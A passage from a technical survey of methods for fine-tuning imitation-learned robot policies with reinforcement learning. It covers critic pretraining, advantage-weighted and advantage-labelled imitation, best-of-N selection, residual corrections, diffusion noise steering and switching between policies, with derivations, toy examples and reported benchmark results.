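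In *OGPO* (2026), the critic's early estimates also fluctuated between too high and too low, and neither pessimistic critics nor extra critic updates removed the initial dip in performance. The paper's remedy compares several critics and changes an action's probability only when they all agree on the sign of its advantage. Errors that shift all of a critic's values equally don't affect this comparison or the choice of action.

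### Does the critic need pretraining at all?

If an offline critic causes so many problems, it may be better to pretrain only the policy. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* on six simulated manipulation tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, fitting a nut on a peg, arranging cubes, handling several objects in sequence, and solving a button puzzle. They cloned a policy from 10 to 100 demonstrations per task, then fine-tuned it with either a critic pretrained on the offline data or a randomly initialised one. For fine-tuning they used EXPO, which adds small learned corrections to the cloned policy's actions.

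Pretraining the critic gave little or no improvement, and on several tasks it made fine-tuning worse. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared with further training. The results were similar with 20 critic updates per step instead of one, and with a second algorithm, RLPD.

According to Dong and colleagues, this happens because the pretrained critic estimates the return of taking an action and then following the old policy, while fine-tuning needs the return of taking the action and then following a better policy. Suppose a plug is stuck, and a cloned policy can either keep pushing or back off and try again. The policy usually fumbles the second attempt, so backing off succeeds 15% of the time and pushing succeeds 20%. An accurate critic for this policy therefore assigns pushing a higher value, even though backing off might succeed 95% of the time for a policy that has mastered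 the second attempt.

To test the explanation, they trained a cloned policy to nearly 100% success and its critic to convergence. They measured how often this critic preferred the actions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the cloned policy's. Its preferences were close to those of critics trained online, but not the same. They also tried three ways of maximising the critic's values during offline pretraining, to bring it nearer to the critic of a better policy. None improved its preferences or the fine-tuning results.

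The first of these tests is weaker than it looks. If the cloned policy were exactly optimal, its critic would match the ideal one by definition. A policy that always succeeds may still be slow, which lowers its discounted return, so its critic can really differ from the ideal one. But the critic may also have been trained on too few alternative actions to rank them correctly, as in Wexler and colleagues' experiments. Dong and colleagues found evidence for this too. A single policy's actions were tightly clustered, and a critic trained on its rollouts gave almost the same value to every action in a state.

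Their remedy is to train several more policies on the same demonstrations, with different random seeds or subsets of the data. Rollouts from all the policies go into the replay buffer from which the critic starts learning. The policies imitate the same behaviour but make different errors, so the critic sees several actions in similar states. On average, this improved fine-tuning performance 1.26-fold over ordinary critic pretraining. It also beat a randomly initialised critic. More policies generally gave better results even when the total number of rollouts stayed the same, and five extra policies did best.

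Changing the critic's objective without adding new data had no effect, while more varied data helped. So the lack of alternatives in the data seems to matter at least as much as the difference between the old and new policies.

The study is still weak evidence against pretraining critics in general. Its offline data are expert demonstrations, and every episode for the three Robomimic tasks is a success, so an offline critic had few failures to learn from. EXPO also limits the damage a bad critic can do by capping each learned correction at 0.1 in these experiments. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* used more varied data for pretraining and found that a pretrained critic helped the policy avoid the initial drop or recover from it quickly.

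### Starting a new critic online

Two methods from 2025 train a new critic at the beginning of fine-tuning. In one of them, Xiao and colleagues' PORL, the pretrained policy stays fixed at first and acts in the environment, taking a random action about one time in ten. The critic trains on this experience with 16 updates per step, and it uses an ensemble of ten networks to limit overestimation. Then the policy starts learning too. PORL needs neither the offline data nor an offline critic, so it works with any cloned policy.

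Xiao and colleagues took a HalfCheetah policy trained with Cal-QL, which scored 48, and fine-tuned it with four different critics. One was Cal-QL's own, and the others came from three stages of an online SAC run, when the SAC policy scored 12, 42 and 52. All three online critics led to faster improvement and a higher final score than Cal-QL's critic, although the one from the weakest stage caused a drop first. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, Cal-QL's critic still undervalued actions outside the offline data, despite the floor at the reference policy's value. However, the comparison favors the online critics because they had already learned from interaction that a real project would have to collect.

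The random actions helped most when the pretrained policy's behaviour was narrow, and made little difference when its training data had been varied. Without the initial critic training, PORL failed completely on hard tasks. On three robot tasks with cloned policies, PORL's performance still dropped at first, but it recovered quickly and reached the best success rates in the comparison.

Shin and colleagues' method, Online Pre-Training, keeps the offline critic and adds a second one. The fixed policy first collects 25,000 steps of experience. The new critic trains on both this and the offline data, with a loss that rewards it for adapting quickly: it takes a trial step on the offline data, then measures its error on the online data. During fine-tuning, the policy maximises

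(1 − κ) × old critic + κ × new critic

In the mazes, κ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so control passes gradually to the new critic. The results on the two large-maze datasets show how much this matters:

| Critics used in fine-tuning | Large maze, "play" | Large maze, "diverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic only | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| New critic only | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| Equal mixture | 59.2 | 75.4 |
| Gradual change from old to new | 78.2 | 90.6 |
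| Gradual change, new critic untrained at first | 1.0 | 33.8 |
| Gradual change, new critic trained without the trial step | 0.0 | 15.2 |

These are averages over five seeds, some with wide margins of error, but the largest differences far exceed those margins. In the smaller mazes, nearly every version scored above 90. Across nine locomotion datasets, the method averaged 104.3, while TD3 with only the old critic averaged 83.6.

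The two studies agree that an offline critic can hold back later improvement, that an untrained critic can ruin a good policy, and that a new critic should train for a while before it is used to update the policy. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also discards the offline critic and briefly trains a new one before the policy changes, but it uses offline data for that training. It argues that a new critic is inaccurate but lacks the systematic bias that comes from long training on one dataset.

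They disagree about whether the old critic is still useful. PORL does without it, while Shin and colleagues found that on the large mazes neither the old critic nor the new one was good enough alone. This may be partly because their old critics were trained differently. Xiao and colleagues tested one from Cal-QL, which lowers the values of new actions. The maze experiments started from a method that restricts the policy instead of lowering the critic's values, so its critic was probably less pessimistic. When the offline data came from a random policy, Shin and colleagues relied mainly on the new critic from the start, because fine-tuning soon led far away from that data.

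Both studies conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that a randomly initialised critic does no worse than a pretrained one. Their small corrections would have protected the policy in the EXPO runs, but they don't explain the RLPD result. RLPD draws half of each batch from the offline data and uses a critic ensemble, which may keep a new critic stable enough. Shin and colleagues likewise found that adding an offline phase to RLPD raised its average locomotion score only from 96.2 to 98.6, even though that phase pretrained both the policy and the critic.

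A new critic also depends on the quality of the policy that generates its first data. PORL did not work on a ball-moving task and a kitchen task where the pretrained policy was very weak. In such cases, Xiao and colleagues recommend RLPD, which starts with a new policy as well as a new critic.

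## Can imitation be weighted by how good each action was?

A critic's slope can lead a policy to actions that the critic knows little about. A more cautious approach keeps the imitation loss and uses the critic only to score actions that are already in the data. *Advantage weighting* makes one change to the loss on each recorded action:

−exp(A(s, a) / β) × log π(a | s)

A is the advantage, and β here is a positive number called the temperature. An action of average quality has a weight of 1, as in ordinary cloning. With β = 0.2, an action that earns 0.2 more than average has a weight of about 2.7, and one that earns 0.2 less has a weight of about 0.37.

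### Deriving the weight

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive the exponential from a constrained problem. Let p(a) be the share of recorded actions in some state that are a. The goal is a policy that maximises the expected advantage, Σ π(a) A(a), while its KL divergence from the data stays below a limit:

Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a)) ≤ ε

The limit matters because the advantages describe the behaviour and the states in the data, so they become less accurate as the policy moves away. A Lagrange multiplier β turns the limit into a price on divergence, and the quantity to maximise becomes

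Σ π(a) A(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) equals a constant c that keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1:

A(a) − β log(π(a) / p(a)) − β = c

Solving for π(a) gives the ideal policy,

π\*(a) = p(a) exp(A(a) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A network can learn π\* by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ π\*(a) log π(a). Since π\* is p times a weight, this is an average over recorded actions of the weighted loss above. Peng and colleagues drop the factor 1/Z, which is the same for every action in a state and affects only how much that state counts in training.

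### What the temperature does

In the three-action task with fixed rewards, one exact update from the cloned policy gives these results:

| β | A | B | C | Expected return | Effective samples per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.295 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.629 | 0.351 | 0.020 | 0.321 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.511 | 0.214 | 0.525 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.820 | 0.904 | 1.5 |
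| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

A large β gives nearly equal weights, so the method approaches cloning, while a small β puts almost all the weight on the best recorded action. The right β is proportional to the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 requires a β 100 times as large.

With β = 0.2, a single update raises the probability of C 21-fold, while a policy-gradient step of size 1 barely changed it. However, the training data must contain C. If the probability of C is 0, it stays at 0 however large C's weight is, and the KL limit would also rule out any policy that used C.

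The last column shows that a small β makes the update depend on very few examples. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, a standard measure of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative. At β = 0.1, each example of C has a weight of about 1,150, so a batch of 100 actions is as informative as between one and two equally weighted examples. Many programs therefore cap the weights, but a cap of 100 would reduce the return after this update from 0.904 to 0.619.

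### From observed returns to a critic

*Reward-weighted regression*, the older algorithm from the analysis of relabelled imitation, weights actions by their return instead of their advantage. This gives more weight to examples from states where returns are higher, though the relative weights of actions within a state stay the same. If every action earns 1 more in one state than in another, return weights with β = 0.2 make examples from the better state count about 148 times as much. Peng and colleagues' method, *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), first subtracts a learned average value V(s) from the return, which greatly improved performance in their experiments.

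In each iteration of AWR, the policy collects episodes, the program adds them to a replay buffer, a network learns V from the returns in the buffer, and the policy trains on the buffer with the weighted loss. The advantage is the observed return minus V.

*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested AWR and similar methods in offline-to-online fine-tuning on HalfCheetah, with 15 demonstrations and 100 weaker episodes as the offline data. Methods that relied on observed returns or on-policy data learned about ten times more slowly than off-policy actor-critic methods. But soft actor-critic, one of the off-policy methods, got worse at first even when it started from a cloned policy.

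BEAR, an offline method, avoided the initial drop but then improved very slowly. It trains a network to model the behaviour in the data and keeps the policy close to that model. Nair and colleagues found that the model's fit worsened as online data arrived, which may have made the constraint too tight. Loosening the constraint brought back the initial drop.

*Advantage-weighted actor-critic* (AWAC) trains a critic by temporal-difference learning and uses it to compute advantages. The policy then trains on samples from the buffer with the weighted loss. Sampling from the buffer keeps the policy near the data, so the method needs no separate model of past behaviour.

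AWAC first trained on a simulated five-fingered hand, using 25 human demonstrations per task and 500 episodes from a cloned policy. It learned to turn a pen in 120,000 steps, equivalent to 20 minutes of practice. It also learned to open a door and move a ball, which the other off-policy and offline methods mostly failed to do in the time available. On three real robots that turned a valve, opened a drawer and repositioned an object, AWAC started with reasonable performance and improved steadily, while the alternatives improved slowly or not at all.

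### Learning values from recorded actions only

AWAC's critic still has a weakness because its training target depends on the current policy's next action, which may not be in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removes this dependence. Its method, *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating the critic on unrecorded ones.

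IQL does this with *expectile regression*, which uses a lopsided squared error. It trains a network V(s) to match Q(s, a) over the recorded actions, weighting the squared error by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below it. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

In the three-action task, V is 0.295 at τ = 0.5, 0.451 at τ = 0.9 and 0.644 at τ = 0.99. The best action has a value of 1.0, so V underestimates the best value even at a high τ when the best action is rare. A higher τ also makes training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues use 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion.

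A second network, Q, trains with the ordinary squared error towards the target r + γV(s′), so it averages over the good and bad states that the same action can lead to. The lopsided loss then pulls V towards the Q-values of the best actions. If that loss applied directly to r + γQ(s′, a′), a poor action that once happened to lead to a good state would look like a good action.

IQL trains the policy separately with the advantage-weighted loss, using Q − V as the advantage and capping the weights at 100. The policy does not influence the critic. Because values pass from state to state, IQL can still combine parts of different episodes.

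Kostrikov and colleagues fine-tuned three methods for a million online steps. These are the average scores before and after:

| Method | AntMaze, six datasets | Robot hand, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 18 → 18 | 16 → 34 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 25 → 39 | 11 → 3 |
| IQL | 62 → 79 | 13 → 41 |

AWAC scored 1 or less on every medium and large maze before and after online training. Weighting had almost no successful behaviour to reinforce in these mazes. IQL started much higher and improved on all nine datasets, but on the two large-maze datasets it reached only 46 and 61 after the full million steps.

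### Stable, but often slow

Both methods are stable mainly because the policy trains only on recorded actions. If the critic overrates a sideways twist of the charger plug, the error has no direct effect on the policy unless the twist is in the data. The weights are also all positive, which avoids the instability that negative weights can cause.

The same features slow improvement. When advantages are small compared with β, exp(A/β) is close to 1 + A/β, so the update is roughly the ordinary cloning gradient plus an advantage-weighted gradient divided by β. On fresh actions from the current policy, the cloning term averages to zero, leaving the policy gradient divided by β. On old data, the cloning term pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour.

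Old data in the buffer can make an update much less effective. After one update with β = 0.2, the three-action policy's return is 0.525. A second update would raise it to 0.904 using fresh data alone, but only to 0.670 if 90% of the buffer still came from the original policy. IQL's smaller gain in the *Cal-QL* comparison fits this pattern, although the two methods also train their critics differently.

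Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied what improves when IQL is trained online. On six tasks, they measured how far the policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal expert. In many of the tasks, this error shrank in the states the policy itself visited but stayed flat in the states of the offline dataset. Online training therefore seems to have helped mostly in states unlike those in the dataset.

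### Giving the policy an advantage label

With weighting, the network learns little from poor actions. An alternative is to weight every action equally and give the network an extra input that marks whether the action was better than usual. At run time, the program always sets this input to "better than usual."

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the advantages are exact, multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage rises gives a policy at least as good as the original. The exponential is one such function, and so is a threshold that equals 1 for advantages above some level and 0 below it. By Bayes' rule, a network trained with this threshold as a label and then given the positive label produces exactly the policy reweighted by the threshold.

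In the three-action task, a threshold of 0 labels B and C positive. The policy then chooses B 96.7% of the time and C 3.3%, for a return of 0.517. This is close to the result with β = 0.2, but C remains rare because the label doesn't distinguish it from B. A threshold of 0.5 would label only C positive and raise the return to 1.0, but only one action in a hundred would be a positive example.

Physical Intelligence used this idea for a large robot model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input just before it generates actions. Their procedure, called RECAP, works as follows:

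1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations of the task, with every label set to positive.
2. Run the robot and record whether each episode succeeds. A human may take over to correct mistakes.
3. Train a value network to predict the number of steps until success, with a large penalty for failure.
4. Label the actions by how much progress they made, then train the model on all the data collected so far.
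5. Repeat from step 2 if necessary.

The advantage compares predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of movement. If the value network predicts 400 remaining steps now and 330 a second later, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. During fine-tuning, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced reliable but slow policies, they lowered this share to about 10%. They always counted human corrections as positive.

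Each round restarts from the pretrained checkpoint to avoid gradual drift. The program also leaves out the label in 30% of training examples, so the model learns its ordinary behaviour as well. At run time, the two kinds of prediction can combine as

π(a | s) × (π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s))ʷ

With w = 1, this is the policy's response to a positive label. A larger w exaggerates the difference between good and ordinary behaviour. Amin and colleagues sometimes used values between 1.5 and 2.5, but high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

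Compared with the model after step 1, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. Some of this gain may come from the human corrections, which are new demonstrations, but the T-shirt test used no corrections. In that test, completions per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 episodes each, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. In a stricter test with one shirt, the policy folded it with the collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 episodes. In box assembly, completions per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

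Later robot projects keep the basic design. *ROVE* (2026) uses it on a humanoid and labels the top 30% of action chunks positive. *DistAL* (2026) rebuilds the method on an earlier Physical Intelligence model and gets its best results by freezing the vision-language part and training only the part that generates actions. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a network to predict the label instead of applying a threshold to an estimated advantage.

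### How a label differs from a requested return

A decision transformer is conditioned on an absolute return, so the user has to know what return is achievable, which changes from state to state. An advantage label compares an action with what usually happens from the same state. The user can therefore set the label to "positive" throughout an episode, and this input is common in the training data, whereas the online decision transformer is conditioned on twice the expert's return.

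The label can also help with stitching. At the junction described earlier, robots from the front door always turn right and earn nothing, while those from the side door turn left and earn 1. If both kinds of episode reach the junction equally often, its average value is 0.5. Turning left then has an advantage of +0.5 whichever door the robot came from, so a policy that sees only the current state and a positive label will turn left. The policy conditioned on return turned right because it was still being asked for the return of 0 carried over from the front door.

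How well the label separates good actions from lucky ones depends on how the advantage is estimated. In the task with a safe reward of 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.1, the true advantages are +0.4 for playing safe and −0.4 for gambling, so a positive label selects the safe action. But if the program computes each advantage from a single outcome, a winning gamble scores +0.5, and a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 labels only winning gambles positive. A policy conditioned on the positive label would then always gamble, as it did when conditioned on a return of 1.

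RECAP is partly exposed to this problem because it uses the rewards and progress that followed each action. *ALOE* (2026) reports a related fault in a phone-assembly task, where this kind of estimate could give a high advantage to closing the gripper on nothing. Its method trains a critic on the actions themselves and uses capped exponential weights, much like AWAC.

### Weighting or following the slope

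Park and colleagues used the same critics to compare AWR's weighted loss with a method that combines the critic's gradient and an imitation loss, as in TD3+BC. They tested both methods in eight environments, with two critics per environment, and tuned each method separately. The gradient method roughly matched or beat weighting in 15 of the 16 settings. The gap was largest on data from exploratory policies. With an IQL critic, for example, the gradient method scored 191 on a walking task and weighting scored 99.

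They give three likely reasons:

- **Limited range:** with a simple policy, weighting produces averages of recorded actions. If every recorded push on a plug used between 2 and 4 newtons, it can't learn to use 5, while a gradient can move beyond the data.
- **Few useful examples:** a handful of large weights can dominate training. On a small maze dataset, a low temperature caused severe overfitting.
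- **Only positive weights:** the loss never directly lowers a bad action's probability. If nearly every recorded state is unique, a large enough network can memorise the one action in each and end up back at plain cloning.

Bounded weights reduce the second problem. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) keeps every weight between 0 and 2. It gives higher weights to actions that make success more likely when the robot is in trouble, and to actions that save time when success is already likely.

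Later results from some of the same researchers don't support Park and colleagues' recommendation to always use the gradient. Frans and colleagues also gave every method the same IQL critic. Across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, advantage labels averaged 37, ordinary AWR 21, and a gradient method with an imitation penalty 2. On eight Robomimic datasets, labels averaged 56, a weighted diffusion policy 46, and FQL, which follows the critic's gradient, 38. Results varied widely between the four seeds. The score of 2 may partly reflect poor tuning, because the researchers tried only three strengths of that method's imitation penalty.

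The two studies are easier to reconcile if the better method depends on the data. Exploratory data include many actions in similar states, which makes the critic's slope more reliable. Human demonstrations cover a much narrower range of actions, so ranking the recorded actions is safer than following the slope beyond them. Most policies pretrained by imitation start from demonstrations. However, both studies compared the methods offline, so they are only indirect evidence about which would keep improving online.

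Amin and colleagues' comparison does use data from a robot's own practice. They trained AWR and a version of PPO on the data that RECAP had collected on the T-shirt and shorts task. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly, and both methods had far fewer completions per hour than RECAP. This favours advantage labels over weighting, but AWR and PPO also started from a model pretrained without those labels, so the difference may not come entirely from the fine-tuning method.

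A better action can still get a positive label only if the policy or a person tries it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores only through the policy's own randomness and human corrections.

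## Can the imitation policy be left fixed and corrected from outside?

Weighting and labelling still change the policy's own weights, which is awkward for many large models. In a diffusion or flow-matching policy, the critic's slope has to pass back through every refinement step. If each of ten steps magnified it 1.5 times, it would end up almost 58 times larger, and *OGPO* reports that gradients do explode like this. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some models also contain steps with no gradient. The Behavior Transformer, for example, first picks one of a fixed set of action clusters, so reward gradients can adjust only the offset it adds to the cluster's centre.

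An alternative is to keep the policy fixed and use it as a source of plausible actions. A much smaller component, trained on rewards, then selects among these actions, adjusts them, steers the process that generates them, or sometimes replaces them.

### Selecting among proposals

The simplest version is best-of-N selection, in which the robot takes whichever of the policy's N proposals the critic scores highest. These are the exact results for the three-action task with fixed rewards and a perfect critic:

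| Proposals | A | B | C | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.295 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.865 | 0.077 | 0.521 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.638 |
| 128 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.862 |

Selecting from N proposals can make an action at most N times as likely, so if the policy never proposes C, the return stays at or below 0.5 no matter how large N is.

The effect on a whole episode can be much larger. Suppose a task has 100 decisions, the policy picks a good action 90% of the time, and one bad action makes the episode fail. On its own, the policy finishes about one episode in 38,000. If a perfect critic chooses between two of the policy's proposals at each decision, it finishes 37% of episodes, and with four proposals it finishes 99%. So a policy that almost never succeeds may already be able to propose all the actions it needs. But a real critic learns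 from rewards, and this policy would rarely receive one.

The critic's training target should also use the selected action. Otherwise the critic estimates the return of acting without selection, which the robot no longer does. *EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting the next action in the target was crucial for fast learning on two Robomimic tasks. This selection takes a lot of computation, because the policy has to generate many proposals for every example in every batch.

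### Adding a small correction

A *residual policy* outputs a correction, which the program adds to the proposed action. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the large policy stays frozen and soft actor-critic trains a small residual network on success signals alone. To control exploration, the method keeps each number in the correction between −α and α, and raises the probability of using a correction from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. Without these limits, the random corrections of an untrained network would spoil a precise task, such as inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance, and the robot would never succeed.

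The method was tested on eight simulated tasks with two kinds of pretrained policy, and it reached near-perfect success whenever the policy saw exact object positions. The best bound α depended on the task. Values between 0.03 and 0.1 worked for stacking cubes, and values between 0.1 and 0.5 worked for pushing a chair. Smaller bounds could limit the final success rate, and larger ones slowed learning. Methods that directly fine-tuned the Behavior Transformer failed on all four tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. However, these methods updated only a small set of added weights, and most started with a randomly initialized critic, so the comparison doesn't rule out better ways of changing the policy itself.

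EXPO combines corrections with selection:

1. The base policy proposes several actions.
2. A small *edit policy* reads the state and each proposal and outputs a correction of at most β.
3. The critic scores both the original and the edited actions, and the robot takes the best one.
4. The edit policy trains to raise the critic's estimate, with a bonus for keeping its corrections varied.
5. The base policy keeps training on the imitation loss, using actions from the replay buffer.

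The base policy therefore still changes, but no reward gradient passes through it.

Step 5 affects how far the method can move from the recorded actions. In the one-state task with the hidden peak at 0, those actions lie near −1 or between 0.5 and 1. If the base policy is frozen and β is 0.1, the best reachable action is 0.4, which earns 0.2. If the base policy refits fully to each improved action, it proposes 0.4 next, an edit moves that to 0.3, and the method reaches the peak in five rounds. Cloning the selected actions can thus extend the range of small edits, but the earlier experiments with frozen flow policies show that cloning online data can also destroy that range.

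On 12 tasks with sparse rewards, EXPO learned up to two to three times as efficiently as earlier methods on average. Its performance did not drop sharply at the start, even though its critic and edit policy both began with random weights. Without the edits, a pen-turning policy fell far short of its best performance. The edits also clearly helped on the square-nut task, even though the cloned policy was already reasonably good there.

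EXPO depended on its demonstrations. It failed to beat RLPD on a ball-moving task with very narrow data, and on the square-nut task its final success rate closely followed the cloned policy's. A version that also adds a bonus for variety to the critic's targets did much better with poor data, learning a nearly perfect policy from demonstrations that gave a cloned policy less than 10% success.

### Steering the input noise

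If denoising adds no further noise, a diffusion policy's starting noise w determines its action in a given state. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) uses this to control a frozen policy. Its method, DSRL, uses a small network to compute w from the state instead of drawing it at random. The diffusion policy turns w into an action, which the robot executes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the small network, treating w as the action and the diffusion policy as part of the environment.

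To see how steering differs from selection, suppose the noise is a single number between 0 and 1. The cloned policy outputs A when the noise is below 0.70, B between 0.70 and 0.99, and C above 0.99. A steering network can learn to output 0.995 every time, so the policy always outputs C, while the 32 samples in best-of-32 selection include C only 27.5% of the time.

The network first has to discover that narrow range. One version of DSRL speeds this up with two critics. The first learns the value of actions from experience. The second learns the value of noise by passing random noise through the frozen policy and copying the first critic's estimate for the resulting action. Once the first critic has learned the value of C, the second can assign that value to all the noise inputs that produce C, including those the robot has never tried. On the square-nut task, this halved the number of samples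 needed.

DSRL worked with very little practice on real robots:

| Task | Frozen policy | Successes before | Successes after | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cube in bowl | Trained on 10 demonstrations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | About 40 |
| Turn on toaster | π0 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put spoon on plate | π0 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The spoon result could be due to chance, but the other two gains are large. RLPD started from the same ten demonstrations and never put the cube in the bowl in its ten test attempts, even when a person had corrected it during training.

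For π0 in simulation, each action chunk contains 50 steps of 32 numbers, so the full noise has 1,600 dimensions. Wagenmaker and colleagues choose one set of 32 numbers and repeat it for all 50 steps. On a Libero task that was missing from the model's fine-tuning data, success rose from about 20% to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps. A residual method and a selection method did not significantly improve success on that task.

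DSRL limits the size of the noise because a diffusion policy is unreliable on noise unlike any in its training. The DSRL paper also acknowledges that a policy trained on narrow data may offer too few different actions to choose from, and that there is no clear way to tell in advance whether it will. This fits the earlier result that DSRL learned much faster when pretraining had preserved more variety in the policy's actions.

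### Switching to a learned policy

Corrections and steering always start from the cloned policy's output. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, train a second, independent policy and choose between the two at every step. To compare them, their method, Q2RL, needs a critic for the cloned policy, which it extracts from the policy's own probabilities. It assumes that the demonstrators chose better actions exponentially more often:

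π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Z(s)

where α is a temperature and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + α log Z(s)

The average of Q over the policy's actions is V(s), the value of the state. The average of log π is minus the entropy H(s). So α log Z(s) must equal V(s) + αH(s), and

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a | s) + αH(s)

The robot runs the cloned policy for a few episodes, and a network learns V from the returns. The policy supplies the other two terms. Dodeja and colleagues set α to 1, which gives these values in the three-action task:

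| Action | Probability | True value | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | −3.66 |

The extracted values have the correct average, 0.295, but rank the actions in reverse order. Rewards enter the formula only through V, so within a state it measures how typical an action is of the demonstrators. This is a reasonable guide to the action's value when the demonstrators were skilled, but misleading when they had bad habits.

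Q2RL limits this problem by giving the extracted critic a narrow role. One copy stays frozen and scores the cloned policy's action. A second copy continues learning from rewards and scores the new policy's action. The robot carries out whichever action has the higher score. The new policy can therefore learn behavior completely different from the cloned policy's. An added imitation loss keeps its movements smooth but can prevent perfect success.

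The switching rule was essential in the ablations, but starting the new policy's critic from the extracted values made little difference to performance. Dong and colleagues found much the same for critic pretraining with EXPO. Dodeja and colleagues still start from the extracted values because doing so makes early exploration safer.

Q2RL improved cloned policies on a real arm, starting from policies trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations. After one to two hours of practice, and at most two and a half, it inserted a peg in all 20 trials, 1.4 times the cloned policy's success rate. On a pipe-assembly task, its success rate was 3.75 times the cloned policy's. On a task of moving parts from bins to a tray, the success rate doubled, even though the bins held two parts in new places and the demonstrations had shown only one part. These results use the best checkpoint from each run, so they may be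 slightly better than a fixed stopping time would give. A person had to reward successes and reset the scene.

IBRL, an earlier switching method with a single, randomly initialised critic, matched Q2RL on the peg task when its buffer contained the demonstrations. It never succeeded on the other two tasks, and it twice pressed the peg against the board so hard that the robot shut down with a fault.

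Q2RL can't yet use most current robot models as its cloned policy, because it needs action probabilities and entropy, which diffusion and flow-matching policies don't readily provide.

### Narrowing a broad policy

Sun and Song combine several of these ideas in DICE-RL. They describe reinforcement learning as *distribution contraction*: pretraining should produce a policy with a wide range of plausible actions, and rewards should then narrow it to the successful ones. The pretrained policy stays frozen, and the action is

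a = π_pre(s, z) + δ(s, z)

where z is the policy's input noise and δ is a learned correction. Because δ depends on z, each proposal can get its own correction. The robot also uses best-of-N selection on the corrected proposals.

The correction trains to minimise

−Q(s, a) + β‖δ‖²

averaged over 16 draws of z. This penalizes large corrections without setting a fixed limit. With β = 50, a critic slope of 1 produces a correction of only 0.01. The program drops the penalty when the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and its estimate is also safely below a return observed in the data. The second condition keeps an overoptimistic critic from removing the restraint.

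On Tool Hang, a simulated task with several precise insertions, DICE-RL raised success from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 episodes, starting from 50 demonstrations. It also passed 90% with camera images as input. EXPO was competitive on two easier tasks but collapsed on the longer ones. DSRL kept the cloned policy's initial performance but learned more slowly. On a real robot, DICE-RL learned to reliably insert a gear with a tolerance of about 1 mm, screw in a light bulb and thread a belt around two pulleys.

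The variety of a policy's mistakes also mattered. In a two-armed transport task, demonstrations from people of mixed skill produced a better starting policy than expert demonstrations did, but fine-tuning then worked less well. The policy trained on the mixed demonstrations failed in more varied ways, and a small correction is easier to learn when the same mistake recurs.

### New actions or a new mixture of old ones

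DSRL is good evidence that much of the improvement can come from reweighting, since every action it takes is an output of the frozen policy. But by choosing the noise, DSRL can produce outputs that the policy would practically never generate on its own. With π0, it repeats the same 32 numbers for all 50 steps, whereas ordinary sampling draws separate noise for each step and would never produce that repetition.

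Sun and Song found that the variety of actions fell most in the states where the critic's estimates rose most, particularly just before and during insertion. They interpret this as sharpening of the pretrained distribution, but the measurement doesn't prove it, because a correction that moved every proposal to the same new action would also reduce variety. They claim only that fine-tuning helps the policy cope with small disturbances, not that it helps in situations unlike the training data.

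Dong and colleagues found that critics for a cloned policy and a fine-tuned one ranked actions similarly, which is more indirect evidence that many of the best actions were already in the cloned distribution. But that cloned policy succeeded almost every time, so there was little left to discover.

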